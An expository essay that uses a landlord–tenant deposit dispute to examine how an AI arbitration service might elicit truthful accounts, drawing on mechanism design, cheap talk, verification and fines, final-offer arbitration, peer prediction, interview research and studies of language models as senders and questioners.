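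The mediator must be willing to give up. Hörner and colleagues caution that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to this. A service that judges its mediator by the number of settlements would undermine that commitment.

The plan also works only because a court can tell a strong case from a weak one. In a dispute over an unrecorded conversation about cleaning, a court would hear the same two conflicting stories as the mediator, so the threat of going to court would give neither party a reason to tell the truth.

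### Models that add their bias to the truth

Language models don't seem to play the one-sender game as the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the sender. In each game, the model saw the true state on a scale from 0 to 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message, for a total of 39,569 messages across the study.

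With no hint about how to play, the models reported the truth plus their bias. If the state was 0.50 and the bias was 0.08, a typical message was "0.58". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. On a scale from 0 (the messages contain no information about the state) to 1 (they reveal it fully), the models scored from 0.96 at the smallest bias to 0.82 at the largest, while the best equilibrium would score from 0.53 to 0.18. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the format rules. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

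Some of the models could report strategically with help. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

The receiver was a statistical program fitted to the models' messages and the true states, so it could learn to subtract a constant exaggeration. Being vague usually left the sender worse off against this receiver, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were choosing to be honest against their own interests. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what models would do if vagueness benefited the sender.

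An arbiter could use the same method if it knew how much a party's model exaggerated. If the landlord's model always adds 120 euros, the arbiter can subtract 120. A service that supplies the drafting model could measure how much the model typically exaggerates by testing it on invented cases with known facts.

However, this works only until the landlord finds out. He could then add another 120 euros, and still more if the arbiter started subtracting 240. The arbiter also has to know the size of the bias, which the benchmark stated in every prompt. A landlord who wants as much as possible has no fixed bias to subtract. He will ask for 200 euros for cleaning whether or not the flat was clean, so the arbiter can't learn anything about the flat's condition from his claim.

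### When the more skilful liar wins

A procedure can lack an honest equilibrium without rewarding the more skilful liar. When the arbiter splits the difference, the landlord always reports "dirty", the tenant always reports "clean", and the charge is always 125 euros. The charge doesn't depend on the facts, but neither party gains from being better at lying, because each report is a single word that anyone can write.

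Skill matters only if the parties differ in the accounts they can produce and the arbiter responds to the difference. Suppose the arbiter charges the tenant 160 euros when the landlord's account is polished and hers is plain, 90 when hers is polished and his is plain, and 125 when they are equally good. If only the landlord can write a polished account, he gets 160 euros whether the flat was clean or dirty, which is 35 more than he would get if their accounts were equally good.

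Suttle and Lillis's results support this extra assumption, since the stronger advocates won more often with every judge. *Verification Required* (2026) also found that models differ in how well they persuade, and that the best persuaders tended to judge other models' messages poorly. A model's skill at writing accounts may therefore be a bad guide to its skill as an arbiter.

Writing skill could also favor honest parties if true accounts are easier to write convincingly than false ones. Some people also find lying unpleasant or fear being caught. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory deals with either hard evidence or cheap talk, and neither includes these costs. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied the range in between and found that the model approaches pure cheap talk as the cost of misreporting becomes small.

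In the cleaning dispute, a lie gains either party 75 euros when the arbiter splits the difference. If both would rather lose 75 euros than lie, both will be honest and the charge will be right. If only the tenant would, she will admit to a dirty flat and pay 200 euros, but the landlord will call a clean flat dirty and she will pay 125 euros instead of 50. The award then depends partly on the facts, but any error favours the party who minds lying less.

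## Evidence, penalties and payments that reward accurate reports

A dated photograph would settle most of the cleaning dispute. If the whole flat was dirty when the tenant left, the landlord could have photographed it, but he couldn't have if only the oven was dirty. The arbiter can then charge the tenant 200 euros if the landlord files photographs of a dirty flat and 50 if he doesn't. A landlord who has such photographs will file them, so the charge is right in both cases.

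The constant-award proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the landlord can report either state whatever has happened. It also doesn't apply when there are fines or side payments, but for a different reason: they make lying cost money.

### Lies that nobody can support

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied procedures in which the truth limits what a party can report. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) defines such a procedure as truthful if the arbiter can detect or prevent every lie that would benefit the party.

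Evidence helps most when the party it favours holds it. If only the tenant had photographs of a dirty flat, she would keep them to herself. A landlord who found a dirty flat but took no photographs gets 50 euros when he deserves 200.

Photographs can exaggerate a little, too. Suppose close-ups and bad light can make a flat look one grade dirtier than it was. A clean flat can then look slightly dirty but not very dirty, and a slightly dirty flat can look very dirty. The arbiter is meant to pay for cleaning slightly dirty and very dirty flats. If it accepts photographs that show either condition, landlords with clean flats will get paid as well. It has to accept only photographs that show a very dirty flat, which landlords with slightly dirty flats can produce by exaggerating. Every award is then right, but only because those landlords misreport, since a landlord who files accurate photographs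 of a slightly dirty flat gets nothing.

Green and Laffont found the condition that rules such cases out, which *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls the Nested Range Condition. It requires that if a party in situation A can pass for one in B, and a party in B can pass for one in C, then a party in A can also pass for one in C. When this holds, a procedure under which parties report truthfully can achieve anything another procedure can.

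Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that in a broad class of problems the arbiter gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. It can do as well by reading the evidence, drawing the right inferences and then deciding. In the varnishing example, when half of landlords still had an invoice, our landlord hid his because silence earned him about 290 euros and the invoice would have earned him 150. The arbiter could get him to file it by promising him at least 290 euros, but the invoice was only useful for awarding him less, so the promise would gain the arbiter nothing.

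Their result assumes that parties can file everything they have, and that each party's private information is unrelated to the other's. The second assumption fails for the state of the flat, which both parties saw. In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2011) assume that everyone knows the same facts, and look for procedures in which every equilibrium gives the right outcome. With three or more people, it can be enough that one of them slightly dislikes lying, provided that for any outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one. Two people dividing a deposit don't meet these conditions.

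Multi-stage procedures like those of Moore and Repullo (1988) can achieve outcomes that a single round can't, but Kartik and Tercieux also point out that these procedures don't help when the truth has no effect on what people want. For example, a landlord wants the money whether the flat was clean or dirty.

### Checks and fines

A check may expose a lie only some of the time, a situation that Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design*, call probabilistic verification. Suppose a lie gains *G* euros. With probability *p* the arbiter exposes it, takes back the gain and imposes a fine of *F*. The lie is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* on average, so honesty is at least as good when:

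*F* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G* / *p*

If a lie is worth 600 euros and the arbiter exposes one in five, the fine must be at least 2,400 euros, which is twice the deposit.

A check can also wrongly lead to a fine for an honest party. If this happens with probability *q*, the denominator becomes *p* − *q*. The table applies this to the 600-euro lie.

| Chance of exposing the lie | Fine needed, no false alarms | Fine needed, 4% false alarms | Average cost to an honest party, 4% false alarms |
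|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11,400 | 57,000 | 2,280 |
| 20% | 2,400 | 3,000 | 120 |
| 50% | 600 | 652 | 26 |
| 80% | 150 | 158 | 6 |

If the fine works as intended, everyone tells the truth and only innocent people pay it. That may be tolerable for a fine of 158 euros, but not for one of 3,000 euros.

When a party can't pay a large penalty, the arbiter must expose its lies more often to deter them. By the first formula, the chance of exposure must be at least *G*/(*G* + *F*). If a party has only 400 euros to lose, the arbiter must expose the 600-euro lie at least 60% of the time, and if the party has nothing to lose, it must expose the lie every time.

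The arbiter doesn't know who is lying, so it can't aim its checks at liars. As *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) notes, the chance of checking someone can depend on the reports but not on the truth. The arbiter can, however, check large claims more often. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out the best way to do this for a teacher whose students report their own scores on a home exam. The teacher must never punish an honest student, and wants to make few checks and give few undeserved marks.

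Applied to the landlord's cleaning claim, their rule could pay 50 euros without a check to anyone who claims 50 or less. It would check a larger claim of *c* euros with probability:

(*c* − 50) / (*c* + *F*)

A landlord whose claim fails the check gets nothing and pays the fine, and everyone else gets *c*. With a fine of 100 euros, the arbiter checks half of all claims for 200. A liar who claims 200 gets 200 half the time and loses 100 the other half, so he averages 50, which he could have had without lying. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their requirements can make fewer checks without giving away more.

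A teacher can give a few undeserved marks without much harm, but in a dispute the other party pays for any undeserved award. A landlord who deserves nothing for cleaning would get 50 euros of the tenant's money. If some people deserve nothing and nobody can pay a fine, the only way to avoid undeserved awards is to check everyone.

The rule also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If checks are noisy, fining every mismatch would sometimes punish honest people. The simplest alternative from Meir and colleagues pays a checked person according to the measured amount, whether or not it matches the claim. Suppose a landlord claims *c* euros, between 0 and 200, and the service checks the claim with probability *c*/200. An unchecked landlord gets *c* + 50 euros, and a checked one gets twice the measured amount minus 150 euros.

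A landlord who deserves 100 euros and claims 100 gets 150 half the time and an average of 50 the other half, so he averages 100. If he claims 200, the service always checks and he averages 50. The check only needs to be right on average. But a landlord who deserves nothing, or the full 200, gets 50 euros too much on average, and one who deserves 100 but gets an unlucky measurement of 60 has to pay 30.

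A party may also fail a check on purpose. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) allows for this in a model where the arbiter hears a claim and then picks a pass–fail test. If the test is to produce a recent varnishing invoice, any landlord can fail by saying he has lost it. The arbiter can therefore reward landlords who pass, but if it rewarded failure, everyone would fail.

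Ball and Kattwinkel also give a way to rank tests for a particular claim. Suppose honest claimants pass test A 90% of the time and liars pass it 30% of the time, while honest claimants pass test B 60% of the time and liars 40%. Test A is better because an arbiter who randomly discarded a third of the passes on A would still pass 60% of honest claimants, the same share as with B, but only 20% of liars.

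### When everyone exaggerates

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a party who finds lying costly still almost always exaggerates, however large the cost. Parties with the strongest cases all make the same highest claims.

Suppose that exaggerating by *x* euros costs a landlord the equivalent of *x*²/200 euros, and that the arbiter subtracts a fixed discount from every claim. Each further euro of exaggeration earns him 1 euro and costs him *x*/100, so he stops at 100. If the discount is set to match this, at 100 euros, a landlord who deserves 200 claims 300 and gets 200, but an equally deserving landlord who claims the true amount gets only 100. A landlord who minds lying half as much exaggerates by 200 and gets 100 euros too much.

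This example ignores the fact that nobody can claim more than the deposit. Landlords who deserve nearly all of it would all claim the full 1,200 euros, and the arbiter couldn't tell them apart.

In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), a model with lying costs fitted people's behaviour best. Senders preferred costless messages. As the sender's and receiver's interests diverged, this communication tended to break down, and senders with the best news began to burn money to make their messages credible. Two people fighting over a deposit have almost completely opposed interests.

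### Final-offer arbitration

Another way to moderate claims is to make each party name an amount and require the arbiter to choose whichever is closer to its own view. An extravagant offer is then likely to lose, which discourages overclaiming. Gabuthy (2014) describes misleading the arbitrator as indirectly costly for this reason.

Suppose both parties expect the arbiter's view to follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the equilibrium offers as:

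*μ* ± *σ*√(π/2)

If the parties expect the arbiter to think the landlord should keep about 200 euros, with a standard deviation of 100, the landlord asks for 325 and the tenant offers 75. Each wins half the time, so the landlord keeps 200 on average. If he asked for 600 instead, he would win only about 8% of the time and keep 119 on average.

*Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration: There is no Median Convergence* points out that the offers still don't converge. Armstrong (2004) describes a variant designed to close the gap, in which the arbitrator imposes its own figure if both offers are above it or both are below it. Farber, in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that greater uncertainty about the arbitrator's preferences pushes the offers further apart. A model whose awards vary a lot between runs would therefore encourage more extreme offers. Farber also found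 that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer. That party wins more often, but presumably for less money, which may hurt a tenant who can't afford to lose.

In Major League Baseball, more than 80% of the salary negotiations that could go to final-offer arbitration settle before the arbitrator has to choose. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* attributes this to risk aversion on at least one side.

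However, the offers depend on what the parties expect the arbiter to think. If there is no evidence about the flat, the parties will make the same offers whether it was clean or dirty. If the landlord's skilful account raises the amount they expect the arbiter to think fair by 50 euros, both offers rise by 50 euros.

### Payment for matching another report

A service can also compare reports from people who saw the same thing. Suppose three neighbours looked round the flat on the day the tenant left, clean and dirty flats are equally common, and each neighbour judges correctly 80% of the time. The service pays each neighbour 10 euros if her report matches another neighbour's. A neighbour who thinks the flat was dirty expects another to report "dirty" 68% of the time, so she earns an average of 6.80 euros by reporting honestly and 3.20 by lying.

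This simple payment fails if 90% of flats are clean. A neighbour who thinks the flat was dirty should still expect a 62% chance that another neighbour will report "clean", so lying pays better. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of another person's report. A report of "dirty" becomes a forecast of a 62% chance that the other neighbour will report "clean", and a report of "clean" becomes a forecast of a 78% chance. The service then pays with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average payment for the forecast a person actually believes. But the neighbours could still agree in advance to report "clean" every time.

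It is easy to reward the neighbours for honesty because they don't care who gets the deposit. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean extended the idea to people who have a stake in the outcome. Their procedure adds a side bet that costs an honest party nothing on average and a liar at least as much as the lie earns.

Suppose the landlord and the tenant saw the flat at different times, and their impressions agree 80% of the time. The landlord's report alone sets the cleaning charge, so he gains 150 euros by calling a clean flat dirty. He also has a bet with the service, which pays him 50 euros if the tenant's report matches his and charges him 200 if it doesn't. On average, an honest landlord breaks even on the bet and a liar loses 150 euros on it, which cancels his gain from lying. If their impressions agreed only 55% of the time, the bet would have to pay 675 euros for a match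 and charge 825 for a mismatch to have the same effect. Danau and Vinella analyse contracts of this kind when there is a limit to what people can lose (limited liability), and find that the ideal outcome is then not always achievable.

The bet must be with the service, because a tenant who took the other side would win 200 euros by contradicting him. Even then, the only other report comes from the tenant, who is his opponent. If he expects her to report "clean" whatever she saw, he does better by agreeing with her, and she pays 50 euros for a flat she left dirty.

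### Natural-language mechanisms

Della Penna (2024), in *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, proposed a mechanism in which people write reports in ordinary language and a language model chooses both the outcome and the payments. If the outcome later becomes known, the payment falls as the model's forecasting error rises. If it doesn't, the payment rises with the model's rating of how consistent the reports are with each other.

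Honesty is then an equilibrium if the reports overlap enough that any lie would make them less consistent or the forecast worse. Della Penna calls this condition over-determination. The outcome is also nearly the best possible if the model is good enough at turning honest reports into decisions.

In one example, three people each have a clue about claim X and three others each have a clue about claim Y. Each clue is right two thirds of the time, and the question is whether exactly one of the claims is true. A prediction market fails here because no single clue changes the odds, so nobody has a reason to trade. A model could combine all six reports, but taking the majority on each claim gives the right answer only about 62% of the time, a smaller gain than Della Penna's phrase "high probability" suggests.

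The proposal assumes that people care about their payments but not the outcome, so it doesn't apply to landlords and tenants. Over-determination also fails when two people disagree about an unrecorded conversation. The model can detect that their reports conflict, but paying for consistency would penalize both parties without identifying the liar.

### Keeping a report out of its own marking

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) allows advisers to have a stake in the decision. The decision can use everything an adviser writes, but the adviser's fee depends on a separate finding, called a label, which that adviser should not be able to influence. This separation is called *settlement factorization*. For example, a floor inspector's report could affect the award, but his fee would depend on whether the report matched the finding of a second inspector who never read it.

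Honest advice is guaranteed to be an equilibrium if:

*m* > *D* + 2*Lε*

- *m* is the margin, the smallest amount by which any misleading report lowers the adviser's expected fee when the label is clean.
- *D* is the most the adviser could gain outside the fee by changing the decision.
- *L* is the sensitivity of the fee to the label, at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible fee.
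- *ε* is the leakage, the largest gap between the probability of any finding under the actual label and under a clean one, given the same decision.

The bound has a factor of 2 because leakage can both lower the fee for an honest report and raise the fee for a misleading one, each by up to *Lε*. Della Penna proves that this bound can't be improved. Suppose an unbiased label would be "dirty" half the time, but the model producing the label is biased and answers "dirty" 55% of the time. An adviser who gets 1 euro for matching the label averages 0.55 euros by always answering "dirty" and 0.45 by always answering "clean". The difference is 0.10 euros, or 2 × 1 × 0.05, even though the adviser can't influence the label.

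Suppose the inspector's fee ranges from 0 to 100 euros, the margin is 30 and the leakage is 5%. Then 2*Lε* is 10, so an inspector who doesn't care about the award will be honest. An inspector who hopes for 15 euros' worth of repeat business from the landlord will also be honest.

The landlord himself could gain 150 euros by getting a clean flat treated as dirty. With the same fee, the 30 euros from an honest report would have to exceed 160, which is the 10 from a lie plus the 150 gain. If the service multiplied the fee by *c*, it would need *c*(30 − 10) > 150, or *c* above 7.5. The top fee would then have to exceed 750 euros to deter a lie worth 150. If a lie could gain him 1,000 euros of the deposit, the top fee would have to exceed 5,000.

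If leakage reached 15%, no fee would be large enough, because 2*Lε* would equal the margin and larger fees would also increase the reward for exploiting the label. The service could reduce leakage by using a clean label at random. For an inspector with 10 euros at stake, it would have to use the clean label more than a third of the time. The landlord would still fail the condition however often the service used it, because a clean label doesn't reduce *D*.

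If the condition fails, the fee doesn't guarantee honesty, though the landlord may still tell the truth. The bigger difficulty is getting a clean label, such as an independent finding about the flat. If the service has that finding before it decides, it can base the award on it and doesn't need to pay the landlord for his report. Fees are more useful for inspectors and other outside advisers, especially when a clean label is too expensive to get in every case or arrives after the award.

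Outside advisers also work better in groups if the service bases each adviser's fee on what the others report. Della Penna extends the example with facts X and Y to larger groups. With 21 advisers seeing each fact, fees based on the shared answer give a margin in favor of honest reporting of at most about 5% of the top fee, because one report rarely changes that answer. Fees for matching the majority of the others who saw the same fact raise the margin to about 29%. This protection fails if several advisers are really one person or are friends of the landlord.

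When a language model produces the label used to mark a report, it is hard to rule out leakage from the report into the label. Testing can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but only the system's design can guarantee that it stays below a limit. The service should therefore either keep the report and any summary of it from the model that produces the label, or add enough calibrated noise to limit the report's influence.

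### What the arbiter must know and enforce

| Device | What the arbiter must know | What it must be able to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What a party could have filed if its claim were true | The award |
| Checks and fines | What a lie earns, and how often checks expose lies and accuse honest people | Inspections and fines |
| Discounts for exaggeration | How much each party exaggerates | The award |
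| Final offers | Enough about the case to form its own view | A choice between the two offers, without compromise |
| Payments for matching reports | How often people's observations agree | Payments to and from the service |
| Fees based on a separate label | The margin, the stake, the fee's sensitivity and the leakage | Fees large enough to outweigh the stake, and a barrier between report and label |

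A service that reads two filings and issues an award could use evidence, discounts and final offers without new powers, but of these only evidence makes a false account harder to support. Checks, fines and side bets would need the parties' agreement in advance and money that the service can collect. The landlord and tenant would not need most of these measures for the cleaning dispute if they had photographed the flat together on the day she left.

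## Questioning the parties and requiring corroboration

An arbiter that notices a gap in an account can ask about it. Suppose the landlord says that the tenant scratched the floor, ruined a cupboard and left the whole flat dirty. He files the photographs of the damage and his two repair invoices, but does not mention the age of the varnish or the leak. The tenant says that the floor was already worn, that a leak ruined the cupboard, and that the landlord called the flat clean apart from the oven. She files the messages about the leak but does not mention the wardrobe.

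### From two accounts to an award

A questioning procedure could have six steps:

1. *List the claims.* The model splits each account into separate claims, and each party corrects its own list.
2. *Sort them.* The model marks each claim as agreed, disputed or unanswered. The landlord's account doesn't answer the claim about the leak, for example, and the tenant's doesn't answer the claim about the scratch.
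3. *Put each claim to the other party.* The model asks about the specific claim and doesn't just invite comments.
4. *Ask for details that somebody could check*, such as dates, documents and the names of people who were there.
5. *Record refusals.* A party can give the information, write "I don't know" or write "I decline to answer". If a reply does none of these, the model asks once more and then records that the party didn't answer.
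6. *Decide, and state the support for each finding.* The support might be a document, an admission, a refusal or only one party's word.

| Claim | Question |
|---|---|
| The tenant scratched the floor | To the tenant: was the scratch there when you moved in? If not, how did it happen? |
| The floor needed 700 euros of work | To the landlord: in what year did the floor last get new varnish? Do you have the invoice? |
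| A leak ruined the cupboard | To the landlord: when did you first hear of a leak, and when did a plumber come? |
| The landlord called the flat clean apart from the oven | To both: which rooms did you look at together? Did you write to anyone about it that day? |

If both parties answer honestly, the arbiter can reach the fair award of 1,000 euros. But if the landlord falsely writes that he has no record of the varnishing, an arbiter that gives him the 290 euros calculated earlier for a landlord who stays silent would return only 860 euros.

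### What a question adds

Until someone asks about the varnish, the landlord can stay silent without lying, and the arbiter can't tell whether he is hiding something or just didn't think it mattered. Once asked, he has to reveal the date, refuse to answer or make a false statement. A refusal is easier to interpret than silence, and a false statement can conflict with other evidence and could lead to a fine if the rules provide for one.

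Some people who would leave out a fact won't lie about it when asked. Suppose again that half of landlords still have an invoice, and that half of those who would hide it file the invoice because they are unwilling to write "I have no record". This makes "I have no record" more believable, so an arbiter that reasons correctly would award about 315 euros to the landlords who still write it, up from 290. Asking the question therefore makes hiding rarer but slightly more profitable for those willing to lie.

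Questions add much less in the cleaning dispute, because nobody can check either party's answer.

### Checking one answer out of several

An arbitration service may be able to make only one check, such as a phone call to a tradesman. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who can check at most one of two facts. The listener can't punish lies and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

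In their first example, two facts each have a score between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely, and the request deserves to succeed if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first score and accept if it is at least 1/2, but this gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which score to show and accepting only if it is at least 2/3. This cuts the error rate to 1/6, the lowest any rule can achieve. The threshold has to be higher because the speaker will show the better score.

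In other cases the listener should choose at random which fact to check. Suppose the landlord deserves 200 euros for cleaning only if both the kitchen and the bathroom were dirty, and a different cleaner did each room. Landlords with one dirty room will claim that both were dirty. If the service always phones the kitchen cleaner, a landlord with only a dirty kitchen will get the money, and if it always phones the bathroom cleaner, a landlord with only a dirty bathroom will. If it rejects everyone, the landlord whose rooms were both dirty won't get the money he deserves. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the error probabilities for these three landlords add up to at least 1 under any rule. Tossing a coin to decide which cleaner to phone reaches this minimum, because the honest landlord always succeeds and each of the other two succeeds half the time.

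Random checks are particularly useful when one fact means little without the other. For example, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradicted each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. The judge can ask the lawyer what each witness said and then check one at random. If there are ten possible stories and every pair is equally likely, this rule is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 9% for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

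With two facts, the listener can always keep the error rate to 1/3 or less. If a share *δ* of requests deserve to succeed, rejecting all of them is wrong with probability *δ*, and a random check is wrong with probability at most (1 − *δ*)/2. The smaller of these is never more than 1/3.

A service that uses random checks should collect specific answers to all its questions before it reveals which one it will check. In other cases, it may do better to let the party choose what is checked. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) describes a hiring procedure in which the employer gains by letting the applicant pick one of several "evaluation tracks".

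### How investigators question people

In the interview technique called *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer first asks for a free account and only later reveals, in stages, what the police know. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022), the interviewer first tells a suspect only that the police have information about a recent visit to the central station, and later that a camera filmed him collecting a package there, with the date and time. Guilty suspects tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts, so they contradict evidence they don't know about and then change their story as they learn more.

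Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies in which liars and truth-tellers differed by 1.06 standard deviations in how well their statements matched the evidence. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between their averages would classify about 70% of people correctly. In *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), police trainees detected deception 85.4% of the time with training in the technique and 56.1% without it. Much of the research comes from a few laboratories.

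Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, consider this the most promising method for human interviewers. But it requires reliable evidence from an independent source. Innocent people also sometimes contradict the evidence, so a contradiction is a reason to ask another question before finding against someone.

They are much more sceptical about judging truth from how a statement sounds. The most widely used method of this kind looks for features such as specific details and admitted gaps in memory. If its users set the threshold to catch 95% of lies, they would also label 75% of true statements as lies. That label would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of the statement being false.

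The usual order of filings in arbitration hinders strategic use of evidence, because the respondent sees the claimant's evidence before answering and can fit the answer around it. A service could collect both accounts and the first round of answers before either party sees the other's file. It would then have to show both parties everything and let them reply, because a decision based on evidence a party never saw would be unfair.

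The arbiter also has to allow that the evidence it puts to a party may be wrong. Research on strategic interviewing has implicitly assumed that the interviewer's evidence is correct, according to *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*. In that study, only a minority of interviewers really adapted when new information contradicted their evidence. In a private dispute, much of the evidence is just the other side's word. The arbiter should therefore ask the landlord "The tenant says you called the flat clean. Did you?" rather than "Why did you call the flat clean?"

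### Details that someone could check

The *verifiability approach* looks at how many checkable details a person gives, such as those involving named witnesses, receipts, phone calls or cameras. Liars want to give enough detail to seem credible but fear details that an investigator could check, so they tend to give fewer of them. Vrij and colleagues report an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers, which rises to 0.80 when the interviewer asks for checkable details. Even then, a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages would classify only about 66% of people correctly.

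Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, asked 410 people to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half said they had had Covid and described it, and the others made up an infection. Some were warned that their details might be checked. The warning raised the average number of checkable details from 4.7 to 11.0 among honest writers, but the fakers gave about the same number with it (2.3) as without it (2.4).

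Nobody checked the details, so a faker could have invented a pharmacy receipt at no risk. Ribatti and colleagues cite earlier work in which fakers responded to a request for checkable details by inventing them, and wrote longer statements than honest people. A service that only counted details would encourage parties to do the same. It has to check some of them, and could do so at random to keep the cost down.

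Requiring corroboration could also be unfair to the tenant in the cleaning dispute. If she and the landlord were alone, she has no witness or receipt to offer, even if she is telling the truth.

### Doubts about cross-examination

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth. Psychologists have found that it can also make honest witnesses less accurate. In a 2003 experiment by Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, five- and six-year-olds answered questions about an event and then faced the kind of challenges a defence lawyer might use. Most changed some of their answers, including correct ones. Adults are less suggestible, but a nervous tenant might still withdraw a true statement when an arbiter keeps challenging it.

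Inconsistency is a weak sign of lying, because people remember different details on different days. An arbiter that treats every change in an account as a lie will penalise parties who correct honest mistakes.

Investigators sometimes ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where everyone was standing. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of a broader set of techniques that includes such questions. Observers judged truth and lies correctly 60% of the time with them and 48% without. But Brennen and Magnussen cite a reanalysis of similar research that found a much smaller benefit than its proponents claimed. The benefit would probably be smaller still in writing, where a party has days to prepare an answer.

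### Models as questioners

In early work on models as questioners, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model cross-examine another about factual claims, such as the claim that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asked questions, followed up on the answers and then ruled on the claim. When it did this three times and took the majority verdict, it caught more than 70% of the false claims, and about 80% or more of the claims it rejected were false.

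Cohen and colleagues attribute part of this success to the follow-up questions, but their tables only weakly support that. In most comparisons, a single examination with follow-ups scored about the same as the version without them, so the gain may have come mainly from taking the majority result of three examinations.

The method relies on false claims contradicting the other answers. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, the questioned model had given at least one more false answer. These models were mostly making honest mistakes. A landlord who knows the truth can choose false answers that are consistent with each other, and would presumably be harder to catch.

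An arbiter also has to decide what to ask. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles with missing information, including murder cases in which the model questioned five suspects over 25 rounds. The models often asked vague or repeated questions and misread timelines. They also uncovered less in later rounds, as their score for finding key facts rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10 but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Detailed human instructions helped little or not at all.

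These models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old, and newer ones may ask much better questions. A service could still reduce the risk by writing a standard list of questions for each common type of dispute. The list for damaged floors would include the date of the last varnishing, so the arbiter wouldn't have to notice that the landlord left it out.

After the parties answer, the arbiter has to find any contradictions. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a model looked for contradictions within individual legal documents. It found 76.3% of them, and 74.4% of the contradictions it reported were real. At that rate, about one in four reported contradictions would be false, so the arbiter should quote the two conflicting statements to the party and ask for an explanation.

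A stricter test would count false accusations as failures. In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law enforcement, a model passes an item only if it identifies exactly the right contradictions and explains them, and it fails if it reports one where none exists. Tests of arbiters could use the same scoring and include honest but untidy accounts.

### Following an evasive answer

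Parties who don't want to lie may give an answer that sounds responsive but concedes nothing. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) tests whether models recognise such answers, using cross-examinations from three well-known American trials. Three annotators with linguistic or journalistic training labelled about 800 turns. They judged whether each answer committed the witness to something helpful, harmful or neutral for the witness's side, or to nothing relevant.

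A prosecutor asked a defence expert how many courts had refused to accept him. He replied that in one case a court had rejected "a line of testimony" for which his own would have laid the foundation. This was a carefully worded but damaging admission. One model's written reasoning first treated the answer as damaging, then went back and forth over the wording and ended with the conclusion that it helped him. In another trial, a witness replied "Are you asking me?" when a lawyer asked whether he was accusing other executives of fraud.

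The annotators agreed with one another at 0.59 about what an answer committed the witness to, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with the annotators at only 0.14 on average. The models were much better at judging whether an answer was relevant and clear, but most answers were both, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

Larger models did better, but reasoning before answering often lowered performance. It clearly made the models worse at judging how much an answer hurt the witness. For the basic labels, the average drop was only 0.02 and could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for current models. The annotators weren't lawyers and may have missed some of the witnesses' tactics.

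A service can make evasion easier to spot by asking narrow questions that call for a fixed form of answer. Suppose it asks the landlord, "In what year was the floor last varnished?" and he replies, "I have always maintained the flat to a high standard." A simple check for a year will show that he hasn't answered, without the model having to infer his motive.

### What a second witness is worth

Suppose a witness would confirm a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 50% probability that the claim is true to 75%. Two independent confirmations have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9, which raises the same 50% to 90%.

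Now suppose the second witness copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise answers independently. The combined ratio is:

3 × [*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)] / [*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)]

| Probability of copying | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% |

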